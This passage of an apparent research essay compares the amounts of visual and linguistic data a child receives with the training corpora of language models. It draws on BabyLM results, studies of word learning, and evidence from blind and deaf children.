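| 3 × 10¹³ (LeCun's recent slides) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 4 × 10¹³ (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (hypothetical) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

For Knoche's corpus, the four-year-old's ratios are about 1 in stored bytes and about 4 in entropy. Whether the child or the text has more stored bytes depends on the corpus and on whether a token is counted as two bytes or three. The child is ahead in every case only in the last column, which has its own problem.

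### Which side has been compressed?

The entropy column excludes more of the predictable content from text than from vision. For text, it excludes everything that a predictor with a knowledge of English could foresee from the whole preceding passage. For vision, the guinea-pig method removed only noise and each cell's own short-term patterns. It left in the repetition between neighbouring cells and everything that someone could predict from a longer memory, such as that the kitchen looks much as it did this morning. Knoche acknowledges that his total doesn't account for this longer-term redundancy.

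Nobody knows how much of the optic nerve's signal is redundant. About seven eighths of plain English text stored at 8 bits per character is. If a model that predicted everyday scenes as well as language models predict English could remove the same share of the optic nerve's signal, the ratio of 4.3 would drop to about 0.5. The true share could be much larger or much smaller, so the 4.3 is not good evidence that a child gets more information than the corpus contains.

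People argued about the same mismatch soon after LeCun's interview with Fridman. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC reasoning tests, had put the visual system's actual information input at under 1 megabyte per second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* originally cited this figure to dispute LeCun's 20 megabytes per second. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, pointed out in a comment that Chollet was describing visual data after compression, while LeCun had compared uncompressed vision with uncompressed text, which can presumably be compressed too. Byrnes granted that LeCun's comparison misleads if vision and text compress by very different amounts, but as far as he could tell, neither man had made any claim about that. The post's writer agreed that the reference to Chollet was misleading and deleted it.

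Byrnes was right about the logic, but Chollet's number has held up well, since it is close to the rate LeCun's slides now assume for each eye. Even the LessWrong post, written before LeCun changed his assumption, gave a figure of about 2 megabytes per second for both eyes and said that using it would divide LeCun's total by ten. It also said the information content was probably orders of magnitude lower still.

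According to Le, LeCun responds to the objection that video is repetitive by saying that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. But the white wall was the most redundant of the three example files and offered the least to learn. A learner needs structure that takes a long time to work out, and a large number of redundant bytes doesn't guarantee that. LeCun's calculation also assigns the same data rate to every waking second, so an hour of staring at the ceiling adds as many bytes to the child's total as an hour in a playground.

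Visual redundancy is also hard for a machine to use. In his published conversation with Manyika, LeCun explained that a model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a film. He added that many people had tried to "tokenize the world" by cutting frames into small squares and feeding them to a large model as if they were words, but that this doesn't work that well.

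### Counting the child's experience in tokens

Developers do cut pictures into squares, however, and this gives another way to count what a child sees. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood if one includes all the senses. He doesn't show his working, but current practice gives a similar number. In the experiments of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, an image is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, and the model receives it as a grid of 16 by 16 squares, or 256 tokens. Researchers often sample video at one frame per second. A child has been awake for perhaps 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds by the age of 18, so

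256 tokens per second × 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 8 × 10¹⁰ tokens.

That is close to 10¹¹, in the middle of Patel's range. By the age of four the total is 1.5 × 10¹⁰, so a corpus of 4 × 10¹³ tokens is about 2,700 times larger, whereas the two were roughly equal when measured in bits.

At 16 bits per token, Knoche's 12 million bits per second become 750,000 tokens per second, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens by age 18. That total is about a thousand times the top of Patel's range and roughly ten thousand times the bottom.

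The gap between 256 and 750,000 tokens per second has two sources. The larger is token size. A visual token covers a square of 14 by 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which comes to 588 bytes, nearly 300 times the two bytes of a text token. The remaining factor of 10 arises because one small picture per second contains about 1.2 million bits, a tenth of what the optic nerves deliver per second by Knoche's figure.

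Visual tokens and text tokens are very different. A text token is a choice from a fixed list, while a visual token is a small patch of picture, often after another network has turned it into a long string of numbers. Adding or dividing their counts makes sense for estimating how much computation training takes, because a model does roughly the same amount of work on each token, but the result is a poor measure of how much information either learner received.

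This casts doubt on the claim in Knoche's post that a child's non-text experience plausibly matches or exceeds a frontier corpus when counted in the tokens a multimodal model would use. (A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text.) His appendix counts bits, not tokens. At one frame per second, or 256 tokens per second, a twelve-year-old has had 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens, about 1/800 of the corpus Knoche uses. At 30 frames per second, the total would be 1.5 × 10¹², still only about 1/26 of that corpus.

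Patel's count has the opposite weakness. Sampling one frame per second saves computation, but much of what a child learns about motion happens between those frames. A cup that falls from a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a model given one frame per second could easily get the cup on the table in one frame and the pieces on the floor in the next.

### Training on text and vision together

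Experiments that mix the two kinds of data test more directly whether one can make up for a shortage of the other. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), with LeCun as one of the senior researchers, trained 2.3-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models learned to predict the next token of text and to recover images and video frames from versions with added noise. A baseline model trained on 520 billion tokens of text alone. Others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included video with recorded actions.

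The team then measured how well each model predicted text it hadn't seen, and found that adding video made almost no difference. On text of the same kind as the corpus, the model with added video did slightly better than the baseline. On a collection of notes from a different source, every model with visual data did slightly worse. Captioned images did the most harm, which the team attributes to the difference between captions and ordinary web text.

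The video had little effect even though there was a lot of it. If no footage was repeated, 520 billion tokens at 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second is about 560,000 hours, or the waking hours of 35 children up to the age of four. Perhaps these models can't yet extract from video what would help with text, or perhaps they had already learned most of it from 520 billion tokens of text.

Predicting text is also a poor test of LeCun's view that models can learn something about the physical world from video. The same team tested how well models predict what a scene will look like after a movement through it, and found that this ability came mainly from general training, for example on video, and less from footage made for the task. This supports his view, though it doesn't show that models could never learn the same thing from text.

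To compare how much data vision and language need, Tong and colleagues fixed the amount of computation and varied how it was split between a larger model and more data. The best split favoured data much more for vision than for language. They conclude that vision is "significantly more data-hungry than language". If that also holds for children, which is far from certain, part of a child's larger supply of visual bytes would only meet vision's greater need for data.

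*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measured how much text data helps a model understand images and how much visual data helps it with language. The researchers held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. Every score for understanding images rose with each addition, most steeply for questions that needed outside knowledge or involved reading text and charts in a picture. When they instead held text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images, scores on language tests fell slightly. Like Tong and colleagues, they attribute most of the drop to the unusual style of captions.

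Some of the benefit from text is unsurprising, because the image tests ask their questions in words. But the models also got better at generating images without a prompt, which doesn't require understanding words. Adding text also lengthened the training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of text from that of more training. Even so, text helped these models with vision far more than captioned images helped them with language, which runs against the idea that language contains only a small part of the information that sight provides.

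*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) measures the trade-off in computation. A model that divides its training between text and images needs somewhat more computation to predict text as well as a text-only model does, but less than it would take to train on all the original text plus the images. This suggests that visual data can replace a little of the text, although a different choice of model size may account for part of the saving.

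Training on images and video also changes the comparison with the child. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, like Llama 4, have learned from images from the start of training. The 520 billion video tokens in the experiment by Tong and colleagues correspond to about 306 terabytes of pixels, more than three times the 86 terabytes that Knoche's rate gives for a four-year-old. A fairly small research model is therefore ahead of the child by the kind of count that put the child 50 times ahead of the largest language models in 2024. The child may still have received more information, because the optic nerve's signal is compressed, unlike the pixels.

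## How many words does a child learn language from?

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so every published total is extrapolated from samples. Researchers record families at home and count the words. Transcribing by hand is accurate but slow, so it usually covers only a few hours per child. Wearable recorders such as LENA can run all day, and software then estimates the number of adult words from the sound without identifying each word. Either method gives an hourly rate, which the researcher multiplies by the hours a child is awake.

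*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) pooled hand transcripts for 42 children from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's 1995 study of young American children and a 2019 re-examination by Sperry and colleagues. The typical child heard 1,537 words an hour from adults. At twelve waking hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month, or about 20 million by the age of three and 27 million by four. The rate varies widely between families. One standard deviation either side of the typical rate is about 900 to 2,600 words an hour, which would give a four-year-old between 16 and 46 million words.

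This calculation assumes that adults talk at the same rate to a baby as to a three-year-old. Frank checked this assumption against four other sets of recordings and found no appreciable change in the rate between 8 and 36 months.

All-day recordings give somewhat lower totals. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) estimated that children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. Frank's estimate for a typical child, 6.7 million, is near the top of that range, possibly because recordings of an hour or so catch a family at its most talkative, while all-day recordings include the quiet stretches.

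The most widely used round number, 100 million words, comes from the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, multiplied Gilkerson's range by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million words, then rounded up. They say children hear less than 100 million words by the age of 13. They also note that the amount of speech addressed to children can vary by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups, so a count of all speech and a count of speech addressed to the child can differ greatly.

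### From thousands to a million

Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* extends to adulthood. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, for a total of about 200 million tokens. He doesn't give the number of hours, but a person is awake for about 92,000 hours (3.3 × 10⁸ seconds) by the age of 18, which at his rate yields 183 million words, or 244 million tokens. Keen readers would get more. Reading at 250 words a minute adds 15,000 words an hour, so an hour a day for ten years adds 55 million.

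The table divides four training corpora by three of these totals, at three quarters of a word per token.

| Training corpus | Child of four (27 million words) | BabyLM limit, age 13 (100 million) | Patel's adult (183 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (0.5 trillion tokens) | 14,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 |
| Llama 2 (2 trillion) | 56,000 | 15,000 | 8,200 |
| Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) | 420,000 | 110,000 | 61,000 |
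| Qwen 3 (36 trillion) | 1,000,000 | 270,000 | 150,000 |

Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, which fits a 13-year-old and the models of 2020 to 2023. Patel puts it at nearly a millionfold. Given his human figure of 200 million tokens, that requires a corpus of nearly 200 trillion, in the upper part of his range of tens to hundreds of trillions for frontier models. A corpus of 10 trillion would make the gap 50,000-fold. The published figures differ mainly because corpora have grown about seventyfold since GPT-3 and because the comparisons use children or adults of different ages.

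None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same abilities. Qwen 3 also had to learn programming, tax law and many languages from its corpus. Developers choose a corpus for what it adds to the finished product, and we can't infer from its size how much of it the model needed to learn, say, English word order. To find that out, we would have to train a model on only as many words as a child gets and then test it.

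### Training on a child's ration

Every year since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt and colleagues equate the smaller amount with what a child hears in the first two to five years of life.

The training text resembles what a child hears more in size than in content. Transcribed or scripted speech made up 56 per cent of the organizers' first corpus, but over half of that speech came from film subtitles. Only 5 per cent of the corpus came from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations with children. By 2025 the share from CHILDES had risen to 29 per cent, but since the second round entrants have been free to use their own text. The 2024 winner mixed the official corpus with educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text generated by a larger language model. Bazin,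 Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that speech to children made up only about 10 per cent of that mixture.

Models also train on their corpus more than once. The first two rounds did not limit the number of passes. In 2025 the organizers capped it at ten, partly because dozens or hundreds of repetitions seemed implausible for a child, and partly because extra passes had favoured teams with more computing power. A model in the larger track can still process a billion words in total. The organizers originally defended repetition by arguing that people also replay memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a strong assumption about how children learn grammar, and that a child hears each sentence once.

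Most winners have moved away from next-word prediction, the method used to train chatbots. They descend from BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, let each layer of the network draw on the outputs of all earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trained a single network both to fill gaps and to predict the next word. One 2025 winner focused on hiding the words its model was worst at predicting. The most popular idea has been to present simple text before harder text, but ordering text by hand has not reliably helped.

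Progress at 100 million words may be slowing. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT under the new limits as a baseline. Its best version averaged 43.5 across all the tests, while the best new model in the 100-million-word track averaged 39.0. There was more room for improvement at 10 million words, where two entries reached 42.3 and the best baseline scored 37.4.

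The 2026 BabyLM workshop will take place in Budapest at the end of October. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The tests for the two original tracks, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), cover grammar, world knowledge and reading comprehension. They also check whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers, and whether the model learns words in roughly the same order as children.

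### Good grammar and little knowledge

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The toys on the shelf are broken" and "The toys on the shelf is broken". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people score around 90 per cent, and their pooled judgements score 96 per cent.

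According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-BERT scores 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, so the model had learned most of what it would learn about these sentences from the first 10 million. GPT-2, a next-word predictor from 2019, scores only 75 per cent after 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on an early copy of the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75 per cent, from a model in the 100-million-word track.

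Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a vastly larger corpus. The ratios in the table are therefore almost no guide to how much text a model needs to learn this sort of grammar. A BabyLM model gets fairly close to human scores with roughly the amount of language an adolescent has heard, although it trains on that language several times. Children reach adult-like grammar much sooner, at about age five and after some 50 million words, according to research that Bazin and colleagues cite.

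Rarer constructions are much harder for the models. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's verb, the second "is", to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had heard only short sentences might learn to move the first "is" instead, producing "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" GPT-2 models do little better than chance on questions of this kind, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million makes hardly any difference. Models trained on CHILDES also do little better than chance on sentences like "Which report did you file without reading?", where one phrase is the object of two verbs.

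*BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models entered in the 2024 BabyLM challenge had learned a wide variety of constructions, including some unusual ones and some that look identical to others with a different structure.

The models do worst on knowledge of the world. In EWoK, a test of basic facts about physical and social situations, a model must pick the more plausible of two continuations, so chance is again 50 per cent. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5 per cent, the highest in the 100-million-word track at the time. Charpentier and colleagues also describe tests of whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children on these tests.

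Evidence that these models benefit from the kind of language children hear is also limited and mixed. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether researchers trained it on 4.3 million words from CHILDES or 4.3 million from Wikipedia. In other comparisons, models trained on speech to children did better. Bazin and colleagues think the equal scores point to a difference in how models and children learn, but the scores could also mean that BLiMP tests what the two kinds of text have in common.

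### Twenty families' conversations

BabyLM gives every entrant the same word limit, which makes it a poor way to study differences between children. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on the speech recorded around individual children. They used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months, and selected 20 families who spoke only English. The families' transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 words and totaled 2.8 million. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, each in two sizes, on each family's transcripts, on mixtures of families, and on all 20 families together. They trained each model five times from different random starting points.

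The models' grammar improved with more text. On Zorro, a test like BLiMP that uses words children know, the larger GPT-2 averaged 55 per cent when trained on one family's speech, 58 per cent when trained on the family with the most speech, and 67 per cent when trained on all 20 families. World knowledge did not improve, and every version scored about 50 per cent on EWoK. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversation at home may contain too little about the wider world, and that children might learn more about it from books and outings.

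I should be wary of reading too much into that flat line, because the transcripts are small samples of what the children heard.

At Frank's typical rate, a child hears the average family's 142,000 words in about eight days, which is too little listening to expect the child to understand the world. Hearing all 20 families' words would take five months.

Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families got noticeably different scores. Some of this difference is noise, since repeated runs on the same text also varied, often by about as much. The best predictors of a good score included how strongly each word predicted the next, how varied the sentence structures were, and how much of the talk came from the child. Studies of children have likewise found that the variety of the language they hear matters as well as the quantity.

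The team also compared how well the models predicted each word with how early children say it. The two were somewhat related, but the models' probabilities predicted the age at which children learned a word no better than a count of how often the word occurred.

To test larger amounts of text, Feng and colleagues used up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults that GPT-4 had invented. Scores rose on all four of their tests, including EWoK, and in most cases more steeply than with the families' speech. However, GPT-4 had learned from a huge corpus, and the conversations presumably contained some of that knowledge.

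### Do children get better at learning?

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank's August 2026 study measured how this changes with age and looked for a similar change in language models. The data came from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents had filled in a checklist at least three times, marking the words the child could say.

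Frank's model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears it. If every drop is the same size, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to the total amount of speech heard. If later drops are bigger, the odds rise faster. The model lets the data decide through an exponent κ:

odds of saying the word at age t ∝ t^κ.

A κ of 1 means that every drop counts equally, and a larger κ means that learning accelerates. The estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13 per cent with κ = 1 and 75 per cent with κ = 11.5, the value for the largest American group. A model with equal drops fitted the data far worse, and implied that children would not learn some of the words on the checklist until they were 21 years old.

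Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. One series had 180 models, trained on 18 different amounts of text from half a million words upwards. For individual words, κ was around 1, with no sign of acceleration. The same statistical method applied to the children's data still gave values far above 1, so the difference between the children and the models doesn't come from measuring them in different ways.

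The models' overall error followed a scaling law, a fitted formula for how prediction error falls as data grows. Each doubling of the text cut the error that more text could still remove by about 20 per cent, however much text the model had already been trained on. On the equivalent measure, children gained more from each doubling as they got older.

Frank offers two kinds of explanation. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, so they get more out of each sentence. They also use what they already know to learn more. A child who knows "cup" and hears "Pass me the cup and the whisk" can guess that the unfamiliar object is the whisk. Language models can do something similar when they learn a task from examples in a prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models had too little training to do this reliably. They cite earlier research in which the circuits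 for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

The study cannot show which of these explanations is right. Frank had no recordings of what most of these children heard and estimated the amount from their ages, assuming a steady rate of speech. The model therefore can't separate the effect of hearing more words from the effect of growing older. The checklists also record what children say, so some of the acceleration could come from children getting better at pronouncing words they already understood. Frank acknowledges that the evidence is a statistical fit rather than an experiment, and presents acceleration as a candidate explanation for the data gap. The language models were small and conventional, so the result may not hold for other designs.

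### Sight, action and conversation

Many people object that comparing word counts alone is unfair to the models. A child who hears "cup" can usually see the cup, reach for it, ask for it and get an answer, while a model trained on text gets only the word. If children learn much of their language from this other experience, counting only words makes them look like more efficient learners than they are.

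BabyLM has tried to supply some of what text alone lacks, including feedback and images. In 2025 a separate track let models learn from the feedback of a larger "teacher" model. The winning model wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner averaged 37.6 across the tests, compared with 37.3 for the organizers' interactive baseline and 43.5 for GPT-BERT, which was trained only on text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models that learned from dialogue and then from feedback. The best scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, against 72 for the baseline, although the models got better at tracking which objects were in which box. Models that learned from captioned images did not beat the organizers' baselines.

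These results are weak evidence against the objection. A grade for a story is very different from a parent's reply to a request, and children may benefit from conversation even though current training methods don't. Patel answers the objection by saying that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else, which is better evidence because it concerns human learners.

The objection is strongest for the meanings of words, where seeing and pointing help. But it doesn't easily explain the acceleration that Frank found. If sight made every spoken word five times as informative throughout childhood, the child would be ahead of the model from the start, but κ would stay the same. κ would rise only if the extra information grew with age or the child got better at using it.

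Sight is less obviously useful for grammar, though knowing what the speaker means may help the child work out which words belong together. Comparing word counts can't separate the effect of that help from the effects of a better way of learning or something the child is born with. The comparison measures how much language is enough for a learner who has everything else a child has, which is about 27 million words for a typical four-year-old.

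## What do blind and deaf people show about sensory data?

People born blind receive no visual data, which makes up most of the bytes in a sighted child's sensory data, yet they grow up about as intelligent as anyone else. Steven Byrnes and Dwarkesh Patel both take this as evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence. Byrnes thinks, though he hasn't checked, that vision supplies over 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. He says that comparisons of people with language models should include blind and deafblind people. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel extends the argument to language, saying that deaf people who rely on signing and reading develop general intelligence with far less than the 200 million tokens he allows a hearing person.

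Zimmermann's estimates for each sense are enough for a rough version of the table Byrnes asks for. The table covers 16,000 waking hours, and its last column uses Knoche's corpus of 4 × 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each.

| Child of four | Bytes received | Share of a sighted, hearing child's bytes | Child's bytes ÷ text bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted and hearing | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 100% | 1.0 |
| Born deaf | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 99% | 1.0 |
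| Born blind | 8.6 × 10¹² | 11% | 0.11 |
| Born deafblind | 7.9 × 10¹² | 10% | 0.10 |

Vision makes up 89 per cent of the total rather than 99, but the objection holds for either figure. If the amount of data were what mattered, blindness would hold a child back severely and deafness would have little effect. Studies of children suggest nearly the opposite, at least for language.

### Learning words without sight

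Blindness at birth is rare and often comes with other conditions, so most studies of blind children's first words have had fewer than ten participants. For *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (2024), Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson collected data on 40 blind children aged 7 to 57 months with no other diagnosis. Parents marked the words their child said on a standard checklist. The researchers used data from 6,574 sighted children to find the age at which a typical sighted child says that many words. A blind child of 30 months who says 300 words, for example, matches a typical sighted child of 25 months and counts as five months behind.

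The blind children were 7.2 months behind on average, but they ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind. About a fifth were ahead of the typical sighted child. Children whose blindness came from the optic nerve or the brain were about 12 months behind, compared with 4 months for those whose blindness came from the eye itself. With so few children, this difference could be chance. If it's real, some of the average delay comes from neurological conditions and not from missing visual data.

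The delay also grew with age, by about two weeks for every month of age. Campbell and colleagues point out that this is partly built into the measure, since a one-year-old can't be 18 months behind. The checklist's norms stop at 30 months, which makes the figures for older children less certain. Still, the delay should have stayed the same if blind children only started late and then learned at the usual pace.

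Blind children don't seem to hear less speech than sighted children. *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children* (Campbell, Righter and colleagues, 2025) compared day-long recordings of 15 blind children and 15 sighted children of similar age and background. Both groups heard similar amounts of speech, with similar variety and sentence length, and just as much talk about things that can only be seen. The only difference was that blind children heard slightly more about past, future and hypothetical events.

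A likelier cause is that sight makes it easier to tell what a word refers to. A sighted one-year-old can follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger to the dog. A blind child can't, and doesn't usually reach for an object that makes a noise until 8 to 12 months.

Grammar appears to depend less on sight. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, a review, describes blind children's grammar as largely on schedule, including their use of complex sentences. The exception is pronouns, which blind children start to use productively only at around four, and they often swap "I" and "you". Some social skills also develop later. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026) reports that blind children are delayed in joint attention, when two people knowingly attend to the same thing, and in passing tests of understanding what someone else sees or believes.

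Blind children miss roughly nine tenths of the sensory bytes that sighted children receive, and their early vocabulary is delayed by seven months on average. They evidently catch up, though researchers don't yet know when or how. By adulthood, people born blind are fluent, and on some tests they process words faster than sighted people. The early delay is real, but it is smaller than we would expect if the bytes themselves were the main source of human intelligence.

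### What blind adults know about colour

People can't perceive colour by touch or hearing, so someone born blind must learn about it from other people's words, directly or by inference. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has used this to study how much people can learn about appearance from language.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave a series of tasks to 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. The blind and sighted participants broadly agreed, but not on everything. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

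Arbitrary facts about colour were harder for blind people. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) that only half of the blind participants in earlier work called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while every sighted participant did. Blind people did much better when there was a reason for the colour. For instance, they agreed with sighted people that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Barratt, who summarized that research for the British Psychological Society, adds that blind participants drew similar conclusions about objects they had never encountered, knowing only what kind of thing each object was.

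Hauptman and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, one for which bright colours serve a purpose, such as a fairy tale book or fruit candies, and one for which they don't, such as an instruction manual or painkillers. Both groups estimated more colours for the first kind, by about the same margin. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and "colors grab a kid's attention", while a sighted one remembered the books at home.

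The researchers measured agreement with rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Individual sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 with the average of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. The researchers also asked a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its answers correlated at 0.50 with those of each group.

This is decent evidence that language carries a lot of visual information, for people and for models. It doesn't show how much a learner could get from language alone. A blind adult who reasons that a children's book is probably colourful has met children and handled books. GPT-4 has done neither and still did fairly well, though it had far more text to learn from.

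Language also seems to leave gaps in blind people's knowledge of finer detail. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind and sighted adults share much of what they know about objects but differ most over animals, for which blind people listed fewer perceptual features. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, another study from Bedny's group, found that when blind and sighted people judged how similar two animals or two places were, their judgements differed most for birds, which people rarely get to handle as they do fruit.

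### Deaf children without early language

Deafness removes only about 1 per cent of a child's sensory data, measured in bytes, but it can cut the child off from language. About 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom don't sign. *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health* estimates that under 8 per cent of deaf children regularly have fluent, two-way conversations in a natural sign language. Hearing aids and cochlear implants help many of the others, but children usually get them months after birth, and they don't fully restore hearing.

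*American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* reports that deaf children who sign from birth pass through the same stages of language as children learning to speak, and reach the same cognitive milestones. Starting soon after birth also seems to be enough. *Systems that support hearing families with deaf children* cites research in which children who first saw sign language within six months of birth had the vocabulary growth expected for their age.

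Deaf children who start learning to sign somewhat later are older when they reach a given vocabulary. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 72 deaf children who had learned American Sign Language from birth with 36 whose hearing parents began signing to them between the ages of 6 and 42 months. Both groups used about a third of the signs on a checklist, but the late starters were 38 months old on average and the others 26. The researchers chose children with matching vocabularies, so the gap of about a year isn't an estimate of the typical delay. The late starters had been exposed to signing for only 22 months, which suggests that they could still learn well.

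The effects of late access to language appear to be more lasting the longer a deaf child waits for it. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* found that the later people learned to sign, the less sensitive they were to the rules of its grammar. The paper describes the effects of too little early language as irreversible. *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* links a lack of early signing to problems with working memory, planning, number and forming concepts, though it also says that many people succeed despite this lack.

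The children in these studies were not randomly assigned to their families. *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* notes that deaf children of deaf parents have fewer other medical conditions and a lower risk of neurological injury, which could explain part of their advantage. Much of this literature also argues for teaching deaf children to sign, and may present the strongest version of that case. But if deafness itself is the problem, it is hard to explain why children who sign from birth develop normally. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* concludes that language deprivation, rather than hearing loss, is the main cause of deaf people's poorer outcomes in language and education.

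A deaf child with no accessible language can still see, and so receives nearly all the bytes in LeCun's calculation. Those bytes evidently don't replace conversation. LeCun could reasonably answer that his point is about how objects behave, which such a child may learn perfectly well by watching and handling them.

The same evidence weakens Patel's point about deaf signers. He doesn't say how much language they take in, and a child whose parents sign all day could plausibly see about as much language as a hearing child hears. Deaf children in families that don't sign most clearly get less, and they are also the ones at risk of lasting harm. Deaf people are therefore poor evidence that a person can manage on very little language.

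### Helen Keller's first nineteen months

Byrnes includes deafblind people in his argument, and Helen Keller, the American writer and campaigner, is the case most people know. But Keller could see and hear until she lost both senses to an illness at 19 months. At LeCun's current rate of two million bytes per second, a child that age has received up to 4.6 × 10¹³ bytes through the eyes, about half the size of the text corpus on his recent slides. At Frank's typical rate, the child has also heard about 11 million words.

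Keller then had little usable language until she was six, when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand. Her later achievements show that a person can learn a great deal through touch, but not what she would have become without those first 19 months of sight and hearing. The same is true of Laura Bridgman, who lost her sight and hearing at about two and learned to read and write at a school in Boston fifty years before Keller.

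People deafblind from birth would be a better test, but they are harder to learn from. *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* calls their risk of late exposure to a first language even more alarming than deaf children's, and says their language backgrounds probably vary widely. If one of them struggles, the cause could be missing sensory data, missing language or another condition.

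### Blind children still act on the world

People born blind are therefore the clearest case, and they learn from more than language. Their other senses deliver about 8.6 terabytes of data by the age of four. The 27 million words a typical child has heard by then would take up about 144 megabytes as text, some 60,000 times less. Anyone who believes that intelligence needs a great deal of raw experience could still argue that the other senses provide enough, and that vision supplies far more than a child needs.

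People can learn much of what sight teaches them, including how things fall and move, through their other senses. A blind child who drops a spoon feels it leave the hand and hears it hit the floor. The child also learns about space by walking into the same table twice, and about cause by shaking a rattle.

LeCun doesn't seem to have answered the argument from blindness directly. He told Fridman that touch rivals sight in bandwidth, which would still leave a blind child with plenty of bytes, but Zimmermann's figures don't support that claim. His view that intelligence needs grounding in some reality is consistent with blind people's intelligence, since the grounding doesn't have to come through the eyes. But if a tenth of the data is enough to ground a mind in reality, it no longer matters much that a child's visual bytes nearly equal a model's text bytes.

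The argument from blindness counts against the claim that general intelligence requires anywhere near as much visual data as a sighted child gets, but it is not evidence that text alone is enough. A blind child chooses what to grasp, pushes it and finds out what happens, whereas a model in pretraining on text gets only what people wrote down. The human equivalent would be someone who had received only words and had never seen, heard, touched or moved anything, and no such person has existed.

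## What do machines learn from a child's-eye video?

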